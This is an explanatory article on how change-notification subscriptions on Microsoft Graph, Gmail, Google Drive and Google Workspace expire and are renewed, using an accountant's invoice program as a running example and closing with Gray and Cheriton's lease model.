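# Expiring API change-notification subscriptions, and what happens to them when the system that renews them stops

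## What is a change-notification subscription, and how can it outlast the program that made it?

A change-notification subscription is a record on an online platform that causes the platform to send a message to a given address whenever certain data changes. Microsoft Graph, the interface that outside software uses to access mail, files and chats in Microsoft 365, offers such subscriptions. So do Gmail and Google Drive, where Google calls them watches or channels. Businesses use them to start other work, such as having a program file or answer an email when it arrives. These subscriptions usually expire, so software has to renew them to keep the notifications coming.

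Suppose an accountant runs a program on her office computer that asks Gmail to notify it of every new message in her inbox. After each notification, the program checks the message and saves any invoice to a folder. According to Google's *Push Notifications*, the request names the mailbox, the labels to watch (here, the inbox) and where Gmail should send notifications. Gmail replies with the watch's expiry time and a number that marks the mailbox's current state. On Wednesday afternoon the accountant shuts the program down. On Thursday morning a customer emails her. Because Gmail still has the request on file and the watch won't expire for days, Gmail sends a notification as before.

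### Polling and push

The program could have polled, asking the mail service at regular intervals whether anything had changed. Polling once a minute takes 1,440 requests a day, and if the inbox gets thirty messages, nearly all of those requests find nothing. Frequent polling can also run into throttling, the platform's cap on how many requests it will serve. This is one reason Microsoft recommends notifications instead in *Set up notifications for changes in resource data*. With push notifications, the platform sends the program a message when a change occurs. Gmail notifications typically arrive within a few seconds.

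Polling leaves nothing behind. Every request starts in the program, so shutting the program down ends the traffic at once. One kind of push has the same property: Shapiro (2026), in *The dream of real-time MCP (and what stands in the way)*, describes streaming, in which a program opens a long-lived connection and receives events over it. When the program dies, the connection closes and the events have nowhere to go. Push to a registered address works differently, because the platform holds the instruction and needs nothing more from the program until the expiry date. (Google advises developers to keep some polling as a fallback, since notifications can arrive late or get lost, so a careful program may do both.)

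### Receivers, resources and permission

A webhook is a web address that a developer sets up so that another service can send it an HTTP request when something happens. The *receiver* is either a webhook and the code that handles its requests, or a message queue, which stores messages until other software collects them. Microsoft offers its queueing service, Azure Event Hubs, for high volumes and for receivers that cannot have a public address. Gmail sends all its notifications through Google's queueing service, Cloud Pub/Sub, which either forwards them to a webhook or holds them until a program fetches them. The *resource* is the thing being watched, such as an inbox, a calendar or a single file.

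A user or an administrator allows an application to reach their data by giving it a *grant*. To use the grant, the application attaches *access tokens*, strings that expire after a short time, to its requests. The platform checks permission when the application asks for the subscription. For example, according to Google's *Notifications for resource changes*, a request to watch a Drive resource succeeds only if it is made from an account that owns the resource or has permission to access it.

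A Microsoft Graph subscription can stop delivering notifications before it expires, because Graph ties an access token to each subscription and uses it to check the receiver. That token generally expires within an hour. After that, according to Microsoft's *Receive change notifications through webhooks*, Graph delivers no notifications until the token is refreshed, though it keeps retrying each one for up to four hours. Renewing the subscription also refreshes the token. Google describes no such second expiry for a Gmail watch, which makes Gmail the simpler case.

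### The record on the platform

When the accountant's program first ran, it created an entry in a database that belongs to Google. The program may keep its own copy of the details, but Google does not consult it. Microsoft publishes the full list of fields in the equivalent record on Graph. They include an identifier, the resource, the kinds of change to report (creation, update or deletion), the receiver's address, the expiry date, and the IDs of the application and of the user or service account that created the subscription. No field refers to the process that sent the request or to the computer it ran on. The application's ID comes from its registration with Microsoft, which exists whether or not any copy of the software is running.

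Graph runs one test before it creates the record. It sends a validation token to the receiver's address, and the receiver must return the token in plain text within ten seconds, or Graph creates no subscription. This confirms that something at the address is set up to accept notifications. The test doesn't check the program that made the request, which may be on a different machine and may exit a second later.

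A subscription normally ends through explicit deletion or lapse. *Explicit deletion* is a request to the platform to end the subscription. Graph uses a delete request with the subscription's identifier. Gmail uses a call to the "stop" method, after which Google expects new notifications to stop within a few minutes. A *lapse* occurs when the expiry time passes without a renewal. Graph then deletes the record automatically and sends no more notifications.

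A program can delete its subscriptions when it shuts down normally, if its developer wrote that step, but not when it crashes or is forcibly killed. Someone else can try to delete them afterwards, but the platform may restrict who can do so. If an ordinary user's account created a Google Drive channel, only that user can stop it, through the same application, and the request must include both the channel's ID and the resource's ID. If the only copy of those IDs was in the dead program's memory, the user may be unable to stop the channel. A subscription with an expiry date still ends without anyone having to act. It is a form of what computer scientists call a lease, a right that ends unless its holder renews it.

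### Sending, accepting and acting

People who complain that a "trigger" is still running after a shutdown may mean that the platform is still sending notifications, that a receiver is still accepting them, or that some code is still acting on them, for instance by filing or paying an invoice. A notification can be sent without being accepted, and accepted without being acted on.

Graph treats a notification as sent once the receiver returns any HTTP success code (one in the 200s). If processing a notification will take more than ten seconds, Microsoft recommends that the receiver queue it and reply "202 Accepted" straight away. A successful delivery therefore shows only that something at the address replied, and the receiver may process the notification much later or never.

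A Gmail notification contains only the email address and a new number for the mailbox's state. Before the code can act on what has arrived, it has to request the list of changes from Gmail, which requires a valid access token. Graph's basic notifications work in much the same way, but its "rich" notifications include the changed data, so a receiver can act on a message's content without making a request.

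If the accountant's receiver ran on her office computer as part of the same program, it stopped on Wednesday too. Gmail keeps sending notifications, and Pub/Sub retries them later when it gets no acknowledgement. No invoice reaches the folder, and she has no reason to suspect that the subscription still exists. If someone restarts the receiver before the subscription expires, notifications reach it again without a new request to Gmail.

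Suppose instead that the office computer only set up the watch, and that the code for filing invoices runs on a rented cloud server with its own access to her mailbox. Shutting down the office program now makes no difference to Thursday's message. Pub/Sub calls the server, which fetches the message, files the invoice in the folder and, if the code also pays invoices, pays it. The office program has stopped, but Google still has a record of the watch, and the code on the server was never part of the process the accountant stopped. To her, it looks as if the program is still running.

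Code that handles a notification can trigger another one, creating a loop, and Google warns developers against this. For example, if the code labels a message, it changes the mailbox, which can trigger a new notification. Such a loop needs a live subscription and a working receiver, but not the program that created the subscription.

The effect of switching the system off therefore depends on how the developer has divided up the work. If one process creates the subscription, renews it, receives the notifications and acts on them, killing that process stops every visible effect immediately and leaves only a record that will lapse. When those jobs are spread across different machines, "switching it off" could mean stopping any or all of them.

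### The timeline from last renewal to lapse

The *lifetime* of a subscription, written L, is the time from its creation or latest renewal until the platform automatically ends it. For a Gmail watch, L is seven days, so an application must repeat its watch request at least that often to keep receiving updates. For Outlook messages, Microsoft sets a maximum of 10,080 minutes, which is also seven days. The *renewal interval*, r, is the time between scheduled renewals. The developer chooses r, which must be shorter than L to keep the subscription active. Google recommends renewing a Gmail watch once a day.

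The *renewer* is whatever process sends the renewal requests. It may be the application that uses the notifications, a scheduled job on another machine, or a background service. In OpenClaw, an AI agent program that people run on their own computers, the Gateway process starts the Gmail watch when it boots and renews the watch automatically, according to OpenClaw Lab's *Gmail PubSub*. The *residual time* is how long the platform keeps sending notifications after renewal stops.

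The sequence of events below assumes that the accountant's program renews its own subscription, that L is seven days and r is one day, and that each renewal lasts a full seven days.

| Time | Event | Expiry date on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The program creates the watch | The following Monday, 09:00 |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | First renewal | The following Tuesday, 09:00 |
| Wednesday, 09:00 | Second renewal, which turns out to be the last | The following Wednesday, 09:00 |
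| Wednesday, 15:00 | The accountant shuts the program down; residual time begins | Unchanged |
| Thursday, 09:00 | A renewal falls due and nothing sends it | Unchanged |
| The following Wednesday, 09:00 | Lapse; residual time ends | None |

The residual time is six days and eighteen hours, which is the seven-day lifetime less the six hours that had passed since the last renewal. The missed renewal on Thursday has no effect that day. Gmail does not treat it as a sign of a problem, because Gmail only requires a renewal within seven days, and the developer chose the daily schedule.

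Residual time starts when the renewer stops, which may not be when the accountant shuts down the part of the system she can see. If a scheduled job on the cloud server had been sending the renewals, the expiry date would have moved forward again on Thursday and every day after that. Residual time also covers only what the platform sends, so a receiver that has queued notifications can keep processing them after the subscription has lapsed.

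A short lifetime seems like a safeguard. If the system that set up a trigger on someone else's platform is switched off, the trigger should expire within hours or days without anyone having to find it. The question is whether and under what conditions this happens.

AI agents have made this a practical question because they now register such subscriptions at a user's request. According to Firerun's *Netlify Events Can Now Trigger ChatGPT Automations* (2026), since October 2026 people have been able to ask ChatGPT to subscribe to events at the web-hosting company Netlify. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, now lists an extension for event subscriptions as final. Anyone who switches off such an agent needs to know whether the notifications it asked for will stop too and, if not, how long other code may keep acting on them.

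## How long do Microsoft Graph subscriptions last, and how are they renewed?

A Microsoft Graph subscription lasts between 45 minutes and 30 days before it needs renewing, depending on what it watches and how long the application asks for. Each renewal sets a new expiry date, which can be no further ahead than the maximum for that kind of data. Microsoft publishes no limit on the number of renewals, so an application can keep one subscription active for years.

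A program uses Graph by sending HTTP requests. The path of each request identifies the data, such as the signed-in user's messages, and the method identifies the operation. POST creates something, GET reads it, PATCH changes part of it and DELETE removes it. Programs manage subscriptions with the same four methods. Suppose the accountant's firm moves from Gmail to Outlook, and she adapts her invoice program to watch the new inbox.

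### The creation request

The program sends Graph a POST request with the details of the subscription it wants. These are the main fields, with values her program might use:

| Field | Value in the accountant's request | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| resource | Messages in her inbox | What to watch |
| changeType | created | Which changes to report |
| notificationUrl | The receiver's web address | Where to send notifications |
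| expirationDateTime | Next Monday, 09:00 UTC | When the subscription ends |
| clientState | A secret string of up to 128 characters | Lets the receiver check that a notification is genuine |
| lifecycleNotificationUrl | Left out | Where to send messages about the subscription itself |
| includeResourceData | Left out | Whether notifications carry the changed data |

Microsoft requires the first four. (Its reference marks the secret string as optional, while its guide to webhooks calls it required.)

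All Graph subscriptions expire, because every subscription request must include an expiry date. Microsoft introduced that rule in March 2016, when the feature was still in preview (Microsoft, 2016). The field holds a date and time rather than a number of minutes, so the program has to calculate the date from its own clock.

A subscription can cover a whole mailbox, one mail folder, or only the items that match a filter. In Microsoft's example, the filter selects unread messages. When the user reads a message, Graph reports it as "deleted" because it no longer matches. On OneDrive for work or school, an application can subscribe only to the root folder, and it then gets notifications about everything inside.

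The permission an application needs to create or renew a subscription depends on the resource. Permission to read mail is enough for Outlook messages. For work files on OneDrive, Microsoft requires at least permission to read and write all files, so an application that only needs to know when files change must also be allowed to change them.

Graph can also refuse a valid-looking request because it exceeds a limit or duplicates an existing subscription. Outlook allows 1,000 active subscriptions per mailbox across all applications, and Teams allows 10,000 per organization. Beyond those limits, Graph returns a "403 Forbidden" error. Subscriptions left behind by programs that have stopped running presumably count towards the limits until they expire. If a request has the same resource and change type as an existing subscription, Microsoft specifies a "409 Conflict" error, with a message that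 identifies the existing subscription. A program that crashes, loses its records and restarts may get this error because its earlier subscription still exists.

### Validation and delivery

Before replying to the program, Graph tests the receiver's address with the validation token described earlier. It sends the encoded token as part of the web address in a POST request, and the receiver has to decode the token and return it with the status "200 OK". If the program has also given an address for lifecycle notifications, Graph tests that too. Graph then replies "201 Created" and returns the finished record, including the subscription's ID and expiry date.

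The receiver must therefore be running before the program requests the subscription. If the same program does both jobs, it has to answer Graph's test while waiting for a reply to its subscription request.

When a customer emails the accountant, Graph sends a POST request to the receiver. For Outlook messages, this takes less than a minute on average and three minutes at most. Notifications for Teams chat messages take less than ten seconds on average, while those for OneDrive can take up to an hour. The notification includes the ID of the new message, the secret string, the subscription's ID and its current expiry date. A receiver can therefore read the expiry date from the notification even if another machine created the subscription. One request may contain several notifications, possibly from different subscriptions.

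If the receiver replies with an error, Graph retries at increasing intervals for up to four hours. Graph also restricts slow receivers. If more than 10% of replies in a ten-minute window take longer than ten seconds, it delays new notifications by ten seconds. If more than 15% do, it discards new notifications for up to ten minutes, and they cannot be recovered. Microsoft does not say that either problem changes the expiry date, so a subscription can remain active while its notifications are not being delivered.

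### Renewal

To renew the subscription, the program sends a PATCH request with the subscription's ID and a new expiry date. If the request succeeds, Graph returns "200 OK" and the updated record. Microsoft advises renewing "well in advance" of the expiry date but doesn't recommend a particular interval.

The same request can change the receiver's address, so the accountant could move her receiver to a new server and keep the subscription and its ID. Microsoft also describes using PATCH to replace the encryption certificate for subscriptions that carry data. Microsoft's list of changeable fields doesn't include the resource or the type of change, so watching a different folder requires a new subscription.

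The maximum lifetime is counted from the renewal request, so the durations of repeated renewals don't accumulate. If the accountant's program renewed six times in one afternoon, asking for seven days each time, the subscription would still expire about seven days after the last request. Sending the same expiration date a second time doesn't extend the subscription further.

Microsoft's wording hasn't always made this clear. Its 2016 announcement measured the maximum "from the time of subscription creation", which could mean that no subscription can ever get older than that. But the same announcement recommended using PATCH to extend a subscription before it ran out. The question came up again in 2022, when ChenguangHe posted *Question about subscription length* on Microsoft's developer forum. ChenguangHe had created a calendar subscription for 24 hours and planned to extend it a day at a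 time. It disappeared after three days, then the maximum, and an attempt to update it returned a "404" error, meaning that Graph could not find the record. Prasad Das of Microsoft replied that a renewal could set an expiry date up to three days from the time of the request. ChenguangHe later reported that the problem was solved but didn't give the cause.

Microsoft is more explicit about Teams subscriptions, which can be renewed for as long as the caller has permission to access the resource. The maximum lifetime therefore limits only the time since the last renewal, so even a subscription with a one-hour maximum can run indefinitely if something keeps sending the PATCH request.

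### Creating a new subscription after a lapse

An expired subscription can't be renewed because its record no longer exists. The program has to create a new subscription with a POST request, and Graph has to validate the receiver again. The new subscription has a different ID, which the program must store for future renewals.

A scheduled job that can only send PATCH requests therefore can't restore a lapsed subscription. A user of Pipedream, a service that runs automated workflows, described this kind of failure in a July 2026 post on its website, *Why do Outlook triggers deployed via Connect stop working*. A timer on Pipedream tried to renew an Outlook subscription every two days. According to the user, each attempt failed because the subscription no longer existed at Microsoft, and Pipedream's code never tried to create a replacement. Pipedream's interface still listed the trigger as active.

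Here an intermediary still had a trigger on file after the platform's subscription had gone, unlike in the accountant's case, where the subscription remained after the program had stopped. Anyone checking whether a subscription is live has to query Graph, because other copies of the record may be wrong.

### Maximum lifetimes

The maximum depends on the resource. Microsoft gives the limits in minutes:

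| What the subscription watches | Maximum in minutes | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| Presence (whether a Teams user is available, busy or away) | 60 | 1 hour |
| Teams Shifts (staff schedules and requests to change them) | 360 | 6 hours |
| Outlook messages, events and contacts, with data | 1,440 | 1 day |
| Teams messages | 4,320 | 3 days |
| Interactions with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant (aiInteraction) | 4,320 | 3 days |
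| Outlook messages, events and contacts, without data | 10,080 | 7 days |
| Users, groups and other directory resources | 41,760 | 29 days |
| OneDrive files and folders | 42,300 | 29 days 9 hours |
| Security alerts | 43,200 | 30 days |

Microsoft loosely describes 10,080 minutes as "under seven days", although it is exactly seven, and does the same with the one-day, 29-day and 30-day limits. The limits of 4,320 and 4,230 minutes are also easy to confuse. Teams messages have the 4,320-minute limit, which is exactly three days, while call records, group conversations and to-do tasks have the 4,230-minute limit, which is an hour and a half shorter. Online meetings appear in Microsoft's list twice, once with each limit.

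The discrepancy is bigger for Teams, where Microsoft's overview of notifications still gave the maximum as 60 minutes in June 2026, while the main list gave three days. The shorter limit probably applies only to subscriptions without an address for lifecycle notifications. Microsoft rejects requests for team or channel subscriptions longer than an hour unless they include this address, and the main reference applies the same condition to Teams resources generally. With the address, a subscription can last up to three days.

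Microsoft doesn't describe what Graph currently does when a program requests a subscription longer than the maximum. In 2016, it told developers that Graph would return a "400" error, but its May 2026 documentation still warns that such requests will fail "in the future". The limits and the warning were the same in February.

Graph may set an earlier expiry date than the one requested, even when the request is within the limit. Nemeth (2025), in *Creating/updating change notification subscriptions does not return the expected ExpirationDateTime value*, reported requesting 10,065 minutes for a message subscription, 15 minutes less than the maximum. Graph usually returned an expiry date only about a day ahead, both for new subscriptions and for renewals. One day is the limit for Outlook subscriptions that carry data, but Nemeth didn't mention requesting data, and nobody answered the post. This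 is a single user's account, and the cause could have been in Nemeth's code. A program that schedules renewals by the date it requested could miss the real deadline by days. Scheduling them by the expiry date in Graph's reply avoids this problem.

### The 45-minute floor

An application can request a lifetime shorter than the maximum. The accountant's program could request two hours instead of seven days and renew every hour. If it stopped renewing, notifications would stop within two hours of the last renewal. Shorter lifetimes require more requests and leave less time to recover from a failed renewal.

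Subscriptions also have a minimum duration of 45 minutes. If the requested expiry is sooner than that, Graph automatically changes it to 45 minutes after the request. A developer therefore can't rely on expiry alone to end notifications within ten minutes of a crash. The range is especially narrow for presence subscriptions, which can last at most 60 minutes.

Microsoft applies the 45-minute minimum to "any request" with an earlier expiry date, which appears to include renewals. If so, a PATCH request that sets the expiry one minute away would leave the subscription active for another 45 minutes, and ending it sooner would require deleting it.

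Microsoft doesn't explain the floor, which seems to be fairly recent. It wasn't in *subscription resource type*, its reference page for these records, in October 2024, but was there by February 2026.

### Why do Outlook subscriptions that carry data expire sooner?

An Outlook subscription can last up to seven days, or up to one day if its notifications include data. To create one that includes data, a program supplies a certificate containing a public key and lists the properties it wants, such as the sender and subject. Graph encrypts the data in each notification with a new single-use key, then encrypts that key with the public key. The receiver needs the matching private key to read the data.

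Developers can include a short preview of a message in these notifications, but Microsoft tells them not to request the full body. The accountant's receiver could therefore identify a likely invoice from the sender, subject and preview without making another request. It would still need access to her mailbox to fetch the full text or an attachment.

Microsoft gives no reason for the shorter limit in its reference, its guide to Outlook notifications, its guide to notifications with data, or its announcement that the feature was generally available for Outlook (Microsoft, 2023). The reason may be security. When a receiver requests a message from Graph, Graph can check the receiver's permission. Notifications with data bypass that check, so Microsoft may want the application to renew more often. If so, Microsoft is inconsistent, because it lists no shorter limit for Teams messages and Copilot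 interactions, which can also come with data.

### Changes to the limits

In March 2016, the maximum for Outlook data was 4,230 minutes, or just under three days, and it stayed there for years. Microsoft's Outlook guide still gave that figure in July 2024, but by October 2024 the general reference gave 10,080 minutes, or seven days. The increase may have come between those dates, or earlier if the Outlook guide was out of date, as the Teams overview seems to be now. The one-day limit that the Outlook guide gave for subscriptions that carried data didn't change.

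Microsoft announced in *Subscription lifetime changes for Outlook resources* (2019) that certain account changes, such as a new password, would end some Outlook subscriptions before their expiry date.

The longer Outlook limit affects only applications that request a longer lifetime. A program that always requests 4,230 minutes still gets just under three days. The Pipedream user cited a three-day expiry as the reason for the two-day timer well after Microsoft had raised the maximum to seven days. But if a program requests the maximum and then stops, its subscription can now last up to seven days after the final renewal, more than twice as long as before.

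## How do Google Drive channels, Gmail watches and Google Workspace event subscriptions expire?

Google's expiry rules differ by API. A Google Drive channel reportedly lasts an hour unless the application asks for longer, and the application can replace it but not extend it. A Gmail watch lasts seven days, and the application can't change that. The separate Google Workspace Events API, which covers Google Chat, Drive and other services, offers subscriptions of up to seven days, or up to four hours if the notifications include the changed data. Applications can extend these subscriptions much as they can on Microsoft Graph.

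| Arrangement | Who sets the lifetime | Default | Maximum | What renewal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive channel, one file | The application, within Google's limit | 1 hour (reported) | 1 day (reported) | Creates another channel with a new ID |
| Drive channel, all changes | The application, within Google's limit | 1 hour (reported) | 7 days (reported) | Creates another channel with a new ID |
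| Calendar channel, events | The application, within Google's limit | 7 days | Not published | Creates another channel with a new ID |
| Gmail watch | Google | 7 days | 7 days | Repeats the original request and moves the expiry date |
| Workspace Events, without data | The application, within Google's limit | The maximum | 7 days | Moves the expiry date of the same subscription |
| Workspace Events, with data | The application, within Google's limit | The maximum | 4 hours, or 24 if the organization delegates access | Moves the expiry date of the same subscription |

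The figures marked "reported" come from a developer and an outside company, because Google's current reference pages don't give them.

### Replacing a Drive channel

Suppose the accountant's clients put receipts in a Google Drive folder, and she wants a program to process each new one. The program can use the files.watch method to watch one file or folder, or changes.watch to watch all the changes in a user's Drive or a team's shared drive.

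Both methods take the same kind of request. The program chooses a channel ID of up to 64 characters and gives the receiver's address, which must have a valid security certificate. The program can also request an expiry date. The channel expires on that date or at Drive's own limit, whichever comes first. The reply and every notification include the actual expiry date.

Google's guide doesn't give the limits. Nango, a company whose software connects applications to services like Drive, gives a default of one hour and a maximum of seven days for changes.watch, and says Google shortens any longer request. A developer's question reproduced in coderapp's *Set Google Drive Push Notification to Never Expire* cites Google's documentation at the time, which gave a maximum of one day for single files and a week for changes. Neither maximum now appears on Google's *Method* pages for changes.watch and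 files.watch. Both are probably still right, but a program should go by the expiry date in Google's reply.

The same developer had hoped to create a permanent channel, because Google's guide says only that a channel "can have an expiration time". Setting the lifetime to either zero or null produced a channel that expired after 3,600 seconds. Another user replied that there was no way to make a channel last forever.

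Google's guide doesn't mention a minimum lifetime either, so a program may be able to request a ten-minute channel on Drive. That isn't possible on Graph, where the minimum is 45 minutes.

To keep receiving notifications, the program has to call the watch method again, with a new ID, before the channel expires. Google's *REST Resource* page for channels lists only one method, which stops a channel, so a program can't change the expiry date or address of an existing channel.

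When Google creates a replacement channel, it sends the receiver a "sync" message to show that notifications are starting. The old channel is still active at that point, so Google warns developers to expect an overlap, during which the receiver gets two notifications for each change. The receiver can tell which channel each one came through by the channel ID in the headers.

Pipedream, the workflow service whose Outlook timer failed in the earlier example, reused the old channel's ID for the new channel when it renewed Drive channels, and its developers wrote a fix in April 2024 (Pipedream, 2024).

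Renewing early can cause duplicate notifications on Drive, but not on Graph. Suppose the accountant's program uses changes.watch to request a new seven-day channel every morning but never stops the old ones. After a week it has seven active channels, so thirty changes in a day produce 210 notifications. A changes.watch notification doesn't identify the file that changed, so the program has to request the list of changes each time, and most of those requests will find nothing new.

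The program could avoid this by stopping each old channel once the sync message for the new one arrives. It could also request a lifetime slightly longer than the renewal interval, such as 25 hours for a channel that it replaces daily. The old and new channels would then overlap for only an hour each day, and if the program crashed, notifications would end within 25 hours of the last renewal instead of within seven days.

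If the program shut down with seven channels still active, they would expire one at a time over the following week. The accountant couldn't get a list of them from Google, because the Drive API has no method for listing channels. Her best record might be the receiver's log, since every notification includes the IDs of the channel and the resource.

### Google Calendar's longer default

Google Calendar uses the same kind of channel, and Google's *Get push notifications* guide tells developers to replace an expiring one in the same way. But Google's *Events* reference gives a very different default lifetime of 604,800 seconds, or seven days, for a channel that watches calendar events. It doesn't give a maximum. In the Admin SDK, which administrators' software uses to manage an organization's accounts, the default is two hours.

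If a developer doesn't set a lifetime, a Drive channel would therefore stay active for at most an hour after the program stops, and a Calendar channel for up to a week. Code copied from one service to the other could behave quite differently after a crash, even though the two requests look almost the same.

### Gmail's fixed week

A program can't request a shorter Gmail watch. According to Google's *Method* page for users.watch, the request has no field for an expiry date, and the date appears only in Gmail's reply. If the accountant wanted notifications to end within an hour of a crash, she could request one-hour channels on Drive. On Gmail, something would have to call the stop method.

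The program renews the watch by sending the same request again. Gmail doesn't give the watch an ID, so the renewer has nothing to store, and the request should work even if the previous watch has expired. A scheduled Gmail renewal job can therefore also restore a lapsed watch, which a job that only sends PATCH requests to Graph can't do.

This is convenient when a watch lapses by accident. But if someone stopped the watch on purpose and forgot about the job, the job's next request will restart the watch.

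Each successful watch request also causes Gmail to send a notification immediately. A program that follows Google's advice to renew daily should therefore produce at least one notification a day, even if no email arrives. A developer can use this daily notification to check that the receiver is still working.

A user on Google Issue Tracker reported that their program sent a Gmail watch request just after midnight on 6 July 2024, and Gmail returned an expiry time one week later, to within a fraction of a second. But the notifications had apparently stopped by 16:02 on 6 July, when an email arrived.

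In another comment, the user described an interruption that began at 11:10 one morning and ended when the program repeated the watch request at 5:00 the next day. The cause isn't clear, but if this one user's account is accurate, a watch can stop delivering notifications long before it expires, and daily renewal can keep such a failure from lasting all week.

### From Gmail to the receiver

Gmail publishes each notification to a *topic*, a named destination in Cloud Pub/Sub. Before requesting the watch, the developer has to create the topic and give Gmail permission to publish to it. The developer also creates a Pub/Sub subscription, which determines how messages get from the topic to the receiver.

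Google calls this record a "subscription", but it is separate from the Gmail watch and applies to any message that reaches the topic, whatever its source.

When a customer emails the accountant, the notification passes through these steps:

1. Gmail finds that the new email matches the watch and publishes a message to the topic.
2. Pub/Sub holds the message for the Pub/Sub subscription attached to that topic.
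3. Pub/Sub sends the message to the receiver's web address (push delivery) or keeps it until the receiver asks for it (pull delivery).
4. The receiver acknowledges the message, by default within ten seconds, to keep Pub/Sub from sending it again.

The seven-day limit applies only to the Gmail watch. According to Google Cloud's *Subscription properties*, a Pub/Sub subscription expires by default after 31 days without activity. Pulls, open connections from the receiver and successful pushes all count as activity. Editing the subscription's settings also restarts the 31 days.

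The developer can reduce this period to as little as one day or turn expiry off. The period can't be shorter than the time Pub/Sub keeps messages, which is seven days by default, so a developer who wants a one-day expiry must also shorten that time.

The Gmail watch and the Pub/Sub subscription expire separately, because the watch depends on the system that renews it and the subscription depends on the system that receives the notifications. Suppose the accountant's office computer renews the watch and a cloud server receives the notifications. If the office computer stops, the watch lapses within seven days and Gmail publishes nothing more. With push delivery, the Pub/Sub subscription remains for another 31 days after the last successful push. With pull delivery, it could remain indefinitely if the server keeps a connection open. While the subscription remains, a single new watch request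 restarts the notifications.

If the server stops instead, the office computer keeps renewing the watch and Gmail keeps publishing. Pub/Sub stores each message for seven days and may then discard it. After 31 days without activity, the Pub/Sub subscription expires. The daily renewals would probably still succeed, because the watch request names only the topic. But even if someone restarted the server, no messages could reach it until the accountant set up a new Pub/Sub subscription.

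If Gmail publishes a message just before the watch lapses and the receiver is down, Pub/Sub can keep the message for a week, or for 31 days if the developer has chosen the longest setting. A receiver that comes back during that time would get a notification from a watch that has already lapsed.

Several mailboxes can share one topic, because each notification includes the email address it concerns. If ten people at the accountant's firm used the program, it would need ten watches, each with its own expiry date, but only one Pub/Sub subscription. Email to a single mailbox with a live watch would keep that subscription active, even if the other nine watches had lapsed.

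A short expiry period on the Pub/Sub subscription doesn't make up for the lack of a shorter Gmail watch. The subscription stays active as long as the receiver is successfully collecting notifications, and it expires only after nothing has collected them for a while, when no code was acting on them anyway.

### Workspace Events subscriptions

The Workspace Events API also sends its notifications to a Pub/Sub topic, so the Pub/Sub rules above apply. Its subscriptions work more like those on Graph. According to Google's *REST Resource* page, the application can set either an expiry date or a duration for the subscription. If the application omits the duration or sets it to zero, Google uses the maximum.

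The maximum lifetime of a Google Workspace event subscription depends on what its notifications contain. If they give only the name of the item that changed, the subscription can last up to seven days. If they include data about the item, such as the text and sender of a chat message, the limit is four hours. An organization can raise this to 24 hours through domain-wide delegation, in which an administrator lets an application act for the organization's users without asking each of them.

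Google doesn't explain the difference on that page. Microsoft also sets a shorter limit for Outlook subscriptions that carry data, but Google's reduction is much larger. A program has to renew a four-hour subscription at least six times a day. If the renewer fails in the evening, notifications will stop by the next morning.

An application renews a subscription by sending a PATCH request. The subscription keeps its ID, so renewal doesn't create a second, overlapping subscription. Google tells developers to set the duration to zero in this request, which gives the subscription the maximum lifetime again. For Drive channels, the developer who tried zero got the default of one hour instead.

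The application can use the same request to change which types of event it is notified about, but not the resource it watches or the topic that receives the notifications. To switch to a different topic, it has to create a new Workspace Events subscription.

Each user can authorize an application to create only one subscription for a given resource, so duplicates can't build up as the seven channels could on Drive. As on Graph, a program that loses its records and tries to subscribe again gets an error. It can then get a list of its subscriptions from Google, find the old one and renew it.

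Google sends reminders before a Google Workspace event subscription expires, then deletes it. The application can't reactivate an expired subscription and has to create a new one. The API's reactivation method works only on subscriptions that Google has suspended because of an error, such as a missing topic.

An application can also watch Drive through the Workspace Events API, which offers events for new, edited, moved and renamed files, comments, and permission changes. The accountant's program could watch the same receipts folder through either interface. If it didn't specify a lifetime, a files.watch channel would reportedly end within an hour, while a Workspace Events subscription that left out the data would last seven days.

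How long a subscription lasts also depends on whether its notifications include file data. In skills.sh's *Watch for Drive Changes*, a set of instructions for AI agents, the sample request asks for data about each changed file and doesn't set a duration. An agent that followed it would get a subscription lasting four hours, or 24 hours with domain-wide delegation. Without the request for data, the subscription would last a week.

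## Why do some platforms make subscriptions expire while others let them run on?

Some platforms make subscriptions expire so that unused ones end automatically. Others set no expiry date so that developers don't have to renew subscriptions. These platforms end a subscription only when someone deletes it, it loses its permission, or its deliveries keep failing. An expiring subscription is a form of lease, an idea that Gray and Cheriton (1989) developed in *Leases* for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server.

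### A lease on a copied file

Gray and Cheriton's workstations fetched files from a server over a network and kept copies of recently used files to save time. A copy goes out of date when someone changes the original, so the server needs a way to stop workstations from using old copies.

A workstation could check with the server before each use that its copy is still current, but this creates a lot of traffic. Or the server could check with every workstation that has a copy before allowing a change. If a workstation doesn't answer, though, the server can't tell whether it has crashed or is still running but cut off by a network failure. The server would have to either wait indefinitely or allow the change and risk someone using an old copy.

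A lease puts a time limit on the promise. Gray and Cheriton give the example of a workstation that runs the typesetting program LaTeX:

1. The workstation fetches the LaTeX file, and the server grants it a lease of ten seconds.
2. Five seconds later, the user runs LaTeX again. The lease is still valid, so the workstation uses its copy without contacting the server.
3. Someone tries to install a new version. The server asks each workstation with a lease to approve the change, and each one that approves discards its copy.
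4. If a workstation doesn't answer, the server waits for that workstation's lease to run out and then installs the new version.

The server doesn't need to detect what went wrong in step 4. If the workstation crashed, it isn't using the file. If it is running but cut off, its own clock shows when the lease has ended, and it must check with the server before using its copy again. In both cases, the new version is at most ten seconds late.

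The same reasoning applies if the server itself crashes. When it restarts, it may have lost its list of leases, but it only needs a record of the longest term it ever granted. It delays all changes for that long, by which time every old lease has expired.

Gray and Cheriton contrast this with the Andrew file system, which in effect used leases that never ended. When Andrew's server lost contact with a workstation, it let changes go ahead. The workstation could then keep using an old copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later.

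An expiring subscription relies on the same principle. Gmail can end the accountant's watch without having to detect whether her program has crashed, lost its connection or been discarded with the old computer.

### How much renewal costs

Short leases free the server sooner after a crash, but they need more renewal messages. Gray and Cheriton derived a formula for the number of messages per second that the server handles:

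**2NR / (1 + R t_c)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | The number of workstations using the file |
| R | How many times per second each workstation reads the file, on average |
| t_c | The usable length of the lease at the workstation, in seconds |

A workstation asks for a lease only when it wants to read a file and has no valid lease on it. That takes two messages, a request and a reply. While the lease lasts, the workstation makes another R t_c reads on average without contacting the server, so each request covers 1 + R t_c reads. Since the workstation makes R reads per second, it sends R / (1 + R t_c) requests per second. Multiplying by two messages per request and by N workstations gives the formula.

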